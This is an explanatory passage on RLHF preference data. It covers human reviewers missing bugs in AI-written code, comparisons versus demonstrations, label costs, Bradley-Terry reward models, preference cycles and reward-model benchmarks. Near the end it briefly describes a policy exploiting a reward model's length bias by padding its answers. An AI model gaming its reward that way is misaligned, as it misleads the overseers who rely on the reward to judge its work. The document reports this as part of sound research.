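In a harder test, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and asked other contractors to review the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write critiques. The bugs were harder to spot than natural ones, and some required knowledge of a particular library, so the comparison was slightly unrealistic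 and put the average reviewer at a slight disadvantage.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated "flawless", which is direct evidence that human judges miss errors in the data used for RLHF. But CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer false problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

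Help can also make judges too trusting. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined this problem in two studies of people judging an AI that is usually right. In one, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also received a research guide from GPT-4. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of help work. People and an AI system each checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using web searches. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several people 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

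Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy further, to 91.3%. Showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much, even when it was wrong. As they gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. So a developer would have to keep measuring whether the help still works.

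### Which tasks the argument covers

The case for having labelers judge answers instead of writing them is strongest when they can assess most of what matters in the time allowed. They can do this for short summaries if they have read the source, and for tone, clarity and whether a response followed an instruction.

Some problems are very hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives two examples. A sudoku takes time to solve but little time to check, and a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A program can check the sudoku, so checking it doesn't require a human judge. Someone glancing at the website can tell whether photos load, but not whether the site protects its users' data.

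The argument for judging answers instead of writing them is much weaker for long factual answers, unfamiliar code, and advice whose effects appear only later. Leike notes that buyers cannot properly assess nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and that the market is full of poor products as a result. A hurried labeler comparing two pages of medical advice has much the same problem, and may choose the page that sounds more confident.

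Asking the same labeler to write the advice would not help, since someone who cannot spot the error would probably make errors too. The developer needs a judge with more knowledge, more time or better evidence. If an expert already knows the answer, a short demonstration may be more useful than a verdict on two long responses, because the expert can write it without checking anyone else's claims.

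## How much a comparison tells and what it costs

A labeler may spend several minutes reading two answers and then record only which one is better. Whether that is a good use of time depends on how much the developer learns from the choice and what else the labeler could have produced.

### One choice, at most one bit

In information theory, a bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice between two responses provides at most 1 bit. It provides less when the developer can predict the choice better than chance. If the labeler has a 90% chance of preferring the first response, the choice provides 0.47 bit on average.

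Christiano and colleagues tried to learn more from each comparison of their robots and Atari players by asking about pairs whose outcome was uncertain. They trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, and sent people the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. One possible reason is that a pair can be hard to predict because the two clips are about equally good, in which case the developer learns very little from the choice.

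A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If the model gives each token of a demonstration a probability of 0.5, each token carries 1 bit, and a demonstration of 39 tokens (the median for customers' prompts in InstructGPT) carries 39 bits. But many of those bits record only harmless choices of wording, while a comparison's single bit is about which response is better, which is what the developer wants to know. So counting bits can't settle which kind of label is more useful, though it helps in deciding how to collect comparisons.

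### Ranking several responses at once

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt because this produced comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but some pairs follow from others, since A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C. There are K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits, which is fewer than the number of pairs.

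| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Maximum bits | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Ranking reduces reading, as the last column shows. A labeler who ranks nine responses reads the prompt once and each response at least once. To make the same 36 comparisons separately, labelers would have to read the prompt 36 times and 72 responses. However, a labeler who ranks has to keep nine texts in mind and may become careless about the order in the middle. Still, reading probably takes up much of the time, and ranking produces more comparisons from the same amount of reading.

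In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same response up to eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and making one adjustment to the model for the whole group. The model then processed each response only once, which saved computing, and it predicted new comparisons much better.

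They also averaged over the pairs of responses to each prompt. Without that step, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, though it carries only about four times as much information.

Counting overlapping pairs can also overstate the size of such a dataset. InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each prompt had. Those pairs carry at most about 150,000 to 610,000 bits, assuming labelers never make a mistake.

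### What disagreement does to the signal

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Random choices would have agreed half the time. To turn the agreement rate into an error rate, suppose that every pair has a truly better response, and that each labeler independently picks the worse one with probability e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

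(1 − e)² + e² = 0.726

which gives e ≈ 0.16. Each labeler errs about one time in six. The information that remains in a comparison is

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.36 bit

so errors on one comparison in six remove almost two thirds of the information. The second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. By the same calculation, they erred 13% of the time and their comparisons carried 0.44 bit each.

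A developer could reduce the errors by asking three people about each pair. On these assumptions, three votes on one pair carry about 0.7 bit, while single votes on three different pairs carry about 1.1 bits in total. So it is better to spread the labels over different pairs if more pairs are available. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could get through as many comparisons as possible.

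Their data also provide a rough check on the calculation. Their labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 17%. If a researcher errs equally often, a majority vote of three labelers should agree with the researcher about 78% of the time. The observed agreement rose from 72% for single labels to 77% for the most common of three. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone chose at random, extra votes would not have raised agreement.

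The error rate depends on the pair, however. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from the same PPO model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a summary from the supervised model with the poster's own. Those rates correspond to roughly 0.23 and 0.49 bits of information per comparison. As a policy improves over later rounds of training and its responses become more alike, each comparison is likely to provide less information.

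Even poor labels can be worth keeping. A labeler who errs 30% of the time still provides 0.12 bit per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that comparisons in which labelers had low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the rest did not help.

Other developers filter their comparisons heavily. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart or averaged out to no preference. This removed about three pairs in ten. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreement.

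### Error or taste

The calculation so far treats every disagreement as a mistake. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two labelers chosen at random will again agree about 73% of the time, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

If judges disagree because their preferences differ, not because some make errors, each comparison carries up to a full bit about the person who made it, but still only 0.36 bit about what most people prefer. More votes would identify the majority's choice more reliably in either case, but here the minority would not be wrong. A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot satisfy both groups.

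A developer could test whether labelers disagree because their tastes differ or because they err at random by showing them the same pair again some weeks later. Labelers with settled tastes would repeat their choices, while those who err at random would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

Stiennon and colleagues give some evidence that judges disagree both by mistake and because they have different priorities. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from oversights or unclear criteria. People also give way to each other in discussions, so the figure may exaggerate this. But seven labelers split four to three over summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary mentioned her worries about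 the dress and the bridesmaids but gave her doubts she had not expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law. Someone who cares most about accuracy and someone who cares most about the gist could both read carefully and still disagree.

Some errors are systematic, rather than random or a matter of taste. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference favored the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may remember best what they read last. If the order is the cause, all labelers will tend to err in the same direction. Such errors raise agreement, and averaging more votes will not remove them. Showing the responses in random order keeps the bias from favoring any particular model.

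### Comparisons or scores

Labelers could instead give each response a score. Two scores on a five-point scale carry up to 4.6 bits and also show whether both responses are good or both are bad. But one labeler's 4 may be another's 3, and a labeler may grow stricter during the day. In a comparison, the same person judges both responses at the same time, so strictness matters much less.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of feedback with a program that knew the true reward in place of people. The program either picked which of two clips had the higher reward or gave the exact reward of each. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better. Rewards there varied widely in size, which probably made the exact numbers hard to predict. On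 the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

This test shows that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from. Because the program never made a mistake, the test cannot show whether people are more reliable when they compare than when they score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summarization and language modeling without evaluating their reliability, and it treats the choice between comparisons and a five-point scale as an open question.

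The objection is slightly too strong, since Stiennon and colleagues did report how often their labelers agreed. But they did not compare those rates with the reliability of scores for the same summaries, and the choice depends on how the two compare. Reliability matters because it affects how well a model can learn to predict people's feedback, as *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues from work on machine translation. Some feedback from customers of online shops was so noisy that a translation system could learn nothing from it.

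Wang and colleagues made the closest comparison of the two methods. Their annotators scored both responses to a prompt for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

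| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring how much better | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, using how much better | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons | 93.7 |

The best models of each kind were practically equal, so these results give no strong reason to prefer comparisons. The table also suggests that developers lose something when they reduce a graded preference to a simple choice. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that some developers do this.

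Scores and comparisons are partly complementary. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. However, the annotators always gave scores first, which may have influenced their comparisons.

The annotators also explained their preferences in writing. Wang and colleagues trained models to read both responses, write such an explanation and then name the better response. These models scored 88.1, while models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0, even though an explanation contains far more bits than a choice. The dataset was small, with fewer than 7,000 tasks, so explanations may be more useful in larger quantities or a more regular form.

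Scores and comparisons also suit different uses. A reward model trained on scores can rate a response as mostly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every demonstration below some threshold. The outputs of a model trained only on comparisons are meaningful only relative to its outputs for other responses to the same prompt. PPO requires little more than these relative values, because it uses them to determine which of the policy's responses to a prompt to make more probable.

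### What labels cost

The price of a comparison varies widely. Christiano and colleagues estimated the labor for 5,000 comparisons of video clips a second or two long at about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent per comparison. The computing for one Atari game cost about $25, so they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little.

Text takes longer to judge. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time for about 65,000 comparisons, and even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison. Labelers spent part of this time writing down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post, because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

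*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written response and $0.67 for a human comparison. The estimates come from different projects, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but they suggest that comparing short texts may cost about as much as writing a response. This is plausible when most of the labeler's work is reading and understanding the prompt, which both tasks require.

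The price per label leaves out much of the expense. Lambert says developers buy comparisons from specialized companies, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000. A typical contract lasts six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. The developer and the company use the first batches to correct the instructions, and the developer can expect to throw much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

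The responses being compared should come from the developer's current model or a closely related one, so the comparisons become outdated if the training software isn't ready when they arrive. The developer also cannot easily postpone the work, because labeling companies schedule their labelers weeks or months ahead. The data costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars in total, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of it probably never contributes to a finished model.

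### Spending the same effort on demonstrations

The summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues cannot show that their labelers' time was better spent comparing summaries than writing them. They acknowledged that a fair test would have had the labelers spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries, then trained a supervised model on those. They called this "prohibitively expensive" and used the Reddit posters' summaries instead.

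A year later, several of the same researchers ran a version of the missing test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The same trained labelers wrote summaries of passages from novels and compared summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one set of models on demonstrations alone. For another set, they replaced half the demonstrations with comparisons and added a round of reinforcement learning.

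With 10,000 labels in total, the two approaches did about equally well. With 20,000, the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons was significantly better than the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The second 10,000 demonstrations added relatively little, presumably because the model had already learned most of what it could from imitation.

Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. If a comparison takes one unit of time and a demonstration takes three, 20,000 demonstrations take 60,000 units, while 10,000 of each take 40,000, so the better model, trained on both, needed a third less of the labelers' time. This is good evidence for comparisons, but only for one task and one size of model, and only as a second step, since every model in the test began with at least several thousand demonstrations.

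*Balancing the Budget* varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons more widely. Raghavendra and colleagues set budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and made 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget demonstrations and the rest comparisons. They tested these splits on summarization, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

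Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, performance generally improved as the share of comparisons grew. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons).

Training without any demonstrations usually worked badly, especially in mathematics. One question asked for the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels together, one at $33 and the other at twice that. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the model kept repeating a meaningless line about a total of "38 + 0". After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it worked through the steps and reached the right answer, $104. The demonstrations had taught it to lay out a solution in steps, which the base model rarely did.

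The researchers then varied the relative prices, with a demonstration costing from a fifth to ten times as much as a comparison. At most price ratios, it was still better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. Spending most of the money on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

The study's design limits what these results imply for RLHF. The training used DPO, which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or PPO. No model had more than 10 billion parameters. The summarization data paired the Reddit posters' summaries with the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had paid for, so that part of the study has the same weakness as the original experiment. In mathematics, GPT-4o produced both the demonstrations and the scores behind the comparisons. The test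 by Wu and colleagues is smaller but more informative about how to use people's time, because the same people wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons.

Developers have made the same choice in practice. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta moved annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons when building its chat models. Lambert reports that Meta collected the comparisons in 14 stages. The budget experiments leave out the cost of repeated collection, because each set of comparisons was bought only once. A developer who relies on comparisons has to keep buying new ones, since they lose some of their value as the policy changes, whereas a good demonstration can be reused to train the next base model.

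## How comparisons become a score

To turn labelers' choices into scores, developers build a reward model from a language model and train it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one labelers chose.

### A language model with a single output

At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers. Its last layer converts the list into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values determine the probabilities of the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that produces a single value, a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the new weights randomly and took the rest of the network from their supervised model. The new layer has only a few thousand of the network's 6.7 billion weights, and training adjusts the old and new weights together.

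The program takes the score at the last token of the response, as Lambert shows in code. A language model computes its output at each token from that token and the ones before it, so only the output at the last token can reflect the prompt and the whole response.

The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. This reduced the computing needed, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

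### From choices to a loss

Training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. A network can also output negative numbers, so the reward model's score r stands for the logarithm of the strength, and the rule becomes

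P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A). The sigmoid is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from assumptions about how people choose. The judge perceives each response's true reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probabilities are exactly those above. These assumptions imply that all judges share one scale of quality and disagree only because of these errors.

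The best scores are those that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign to get something to minimize. Each comparison then contributes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores one summary of the beach post 1.2 and another 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first is 0.69. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the gap, has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and training widens the gap in proportion to it. If the labeler prefers the second summary, the loss is 1.17 and the gradient has size 0.69, so training pushes the gap the other way more than twice as strongly.

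| Lead of the preferred response | Predicted probability | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

Comparisons that the model already predicts confidently have little effect on it, and most of the learning comes from its mistakes and near-ties.

Disagreement among labelers keeps the gap between two summaries' scores finite. If 84% of labelers prefer the first summary, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.84, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.66. If every labeler agreed, a wider gap would always lower the loss, so the network could keep widening it to fit the training examples. Lambert says developers typically train reward models for only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

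This loss doesn't account for how strongly the labeler preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap, using a larger margin when the labeler had marked a stronger preference. With a margin of 1, a gap of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37, so the model has to score the two responses further apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank at larger scale.

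### Where zero is

Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero is on the scale. Doubling every score would raise the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83, so the comparisons do determine the size of the gaps.

Zeng and colleagues note that many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and that fixing the reward of one reference response leaves only one. Stiennon and colleagues similarly shifted all the scores after training so that the Reddit posters' own summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. If the demonstrations average 5.3, the program subtracts 5.3 from every score. A positive score then means, roughly, that a labeler would probably prefer the response to a typical demonstration.

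Shifting every score in the dataset by the same amount still doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. The reward model could add 2 to the score of every response about taxes, leave the scores of poems unchanged, and predict every comparison just as well. A tax answer with a score of 3 might then be no better for its prompt than a poem with a score of 1 is for its own.

### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

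The Bradley-Terry model assumes more than that people can rank responses. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. The scores in each pair must then differ by 0.8, so the scores of A and C must differ by 1.6, and labelers should prefer A to C 83% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the preferences still rank the responses A, B, C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the exact condition, which is that the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Developers fit the model whether or not this condition holds, and when it doesn't, the scores only approximate the labelers' preference rates.

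The clearest violation is a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a single score cannot represent a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes human cycles to people judging different pairs by different qualities. For example, accuracy might decide between A and B, tone between B and C, and length between C and A.

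A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no member's do. Suppose a third of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. This kind of cycle is an old result in voting theory, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for cycles in the choices of language models, which may switch between several consistent orderings.

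It is hard to tell how much cycles matter in practice. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a 10.8% rate of inconsistent triples when Llama 3 8B judged responses, but mistakes could account for a rate that high. If a judge with perfectly ordered preferences errs on one pair in six, about 14% of triples come out as cycles. The Bradley-Terry model allows for these accidental cycles. A cycle refutes the model only if it persists over many judgments of the same three pairs.

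Settled disagreement between groups is probably the more serious problem. Suppose half the labelers strongly favor A, with a gap of 3 on their own scale, and half mildly favor B, with a gap of 1. The first half choose A 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so A is chosen 61% of the time overall. From these choices the reward model learns a gap of 0.45 in favor of A, less than half the groups' average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Much of the strength of each preference is lost because labelers can only choose one response. PPO then trains a single policy on the merged score, so the people who favor B get a policy that leans toward A.

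More pairwise comparisons would not reveal the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying different kinds of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, suppose half the labelers rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The pairwise data are identical, even though everyone puts B in the middle in the first population and A in the second. InstructGPT's rankings contain this information, but the loss splits each ranking into pairs and does not use it.

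### Scoring pairs instead of responses

One alternative is a general preference model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced for language models. It gives each response several numbers instead of one and computes a score for each pair. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the score of A against B is the sine of the angle from B to A. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. This model can represent a cycle. If three responses are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into a 70% chance of winning. Larger versions add up the scores from several such pairs of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt.

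To test the idea, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built sets of cyclic preferences by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in each cycle right. The test shows what a general model can represent, but not how often people's preferences form cycles, because the cycles here were deliberate.

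Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used such a model for reinforcement learning in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Bradley-Terry model and a general model on the same comparisons, then used each to train Llama 3 8B Instruct with GRPO or a variant of it. GPT-4 Turbo judged each policy's responses against its own. After three passes over the prompts, the length-corrected win rate was 56.5% for the policy trained with the general model and 41.9% for the one trained with the Bradley-Terry model.

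Besides using the general model, GPRL differs by putting each dimension of the preference on an equal footing and reducing the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate. Without that reduction, the win rate was 3.7 points lower. With one pair of coordinates instead of three, it was 44.2%. The Bradley-Terry policy had peaked before the third pass and was getting worse, so comparing the two policies at their best would have given a smaller difference. When Umer and colleagues used the general model with two other training methods, at two sizes each, its length-corrected win rate was lower than the Bradley-Terry model's in all four cases.

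GPRL's gain probably has little to do with cycles. To decide which responses to reinforce, GPRL averages each response's scores against the others in its group. In an even cycle of three, each response beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same amount, so each average is zero. Equal Bradley-Terry scores would have the same effect on training. However accurately the model represents a cycle, there is no best response in it to train toward. The improvement more likely comes from keeping several qualities separate, so that a policy gains less by improving one at the expense of the rest. A general model trained on merged comparisons still reflects the merged group, and doesn't help people with minority tastes.

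### Why so few comparisons are enough

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on about 65,000 comparisons. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so together they contain at most about eight kilobytes of information, far too little to teach a network to read English. The network learned that in pretraining, along with much of what distinguishes a clear and faithful summary from a bad one. The comparisons only have to teach it which of the differences it can already detect matter to the labelers, and by how much.

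Several tests by Stiennon and colleagues support this account. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. They also swapped the people in a summary, reversing who did what to whom. In a third test, reward models trained only on Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the first two tests and the percentage of agreement with labelers for the news test.

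| Test | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small improving edits | 79.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| People's roles swapped | 92.9 | 97.2 | not given |
| News summaries | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

On news, the larger model agreed with labelers almost as often as they agreed with one another, though it had never trained on comparisons of news summaries. It must have learned something about summaries in general, not just summaries of Reddit posts.

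Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues give more direct evidence in *RewardBench 2* (2025). They trained many reward models on the same comparisons but from different starting models. Reward models that started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematics better than Llama-based ones ten times their size. The choice of comparisons had no clear effect on how well they judged mathematics.

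A pretrained network's own probabilities cannot replace a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried choosing whichever summary their supervised model assigned a higher probability. On pairs of summaries from policies trained on human feedback, this method agreed with labelers at most half the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. Using a larger supervised model did not reliably help. The network may contain the knowledge needed to judge a summary, but its probabilities measure how likely a person is to write the text. Comparisons are needed to turn that knowledge into a judgment.

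To measure the value of more data, the researchers trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single person.

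These rates come from carefully supervised labels on one task, and later results are less regular. *RM-R1* (2025) points to two families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined did worse than one trained on the developers' own curated mixture. Adding comparisons helps much less when many of them are careless or inconsistent. Extra passes over good comparisons sometimes help, despite the usual advice against them. Malik and colleagues list the best reward model they trained from each of eighteen combinations of starting model and data, and eight of those models had made two passes.

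### New people and longer answers

A reward model also has to predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the remaining group 69.6%.

The first figure is close to the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with one another, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. If the disagreements were all random errors, the reward model picked the better response about 83% of the time. The drop of only about 3 points for new labelers is reassuring, but all five groups belonged to the same screened team, so the result does not show how well the model would predict the public's choices.

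Reward models can also learn to favor longer text. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues chose the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Length probably helped predict which summaries people preferred in the training comparisons, and the model relied on it even where it was misleading. A policy can exploit this by padding its answers. In 2026, *Rufus-Air* still subtracted a length penalty from the learned reward.

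Fitting the scores more closely would not remove such a bias. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that if judges consistently favor a familiar format or a certain length, that preference fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and becomes part of the reward. When two responses differ more in format than in the qualities the judges paid attention to, the reward model can rank them in the wrong order.

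### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on the first RewardBench, and their scores no longer reliably predicted how good the resulting policies would be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

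Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than the first version, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished real conversations. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every real color above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green. The top model in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1% overall but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

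*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) used the same benchmark to check the probabilities that the scores imply. Responses that a reward model's scores give a 70% chance of being the best of four should be the best about 70% of the time. Reward models that did well on this check also tended to be accurate, but the rankings by calibration and by accuracy differed enough that a developer cannot infer one from the other.

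A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had a fixed language model write 16 responses to each prompt on several standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 accuracy and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The policy started at 54.1. It ended lower with very weak reward models than with decent ones, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. This mismatch mattered even when both starting models were derived from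 Meta's Llama 3.1 by different routes. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

Picking the best of 16 requires a reward model to score only ordinary responses from a model that stays the same, whereas PPO changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses that the benchmark does not include. The developers of *Rufus-Air* met a related problem when choosing prompts. Their reward model separated preferred from rejected responses more widely in HelpSteer3 than in any other dataset they examined, but it could not score the policy's own answers to those prompts consistently during training.

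Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the policy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that this is because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some affect training more than others. If a bad response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it less likely, even if its exact score is wrong. Mistakes about responses the policy almost never generates also have little effect.

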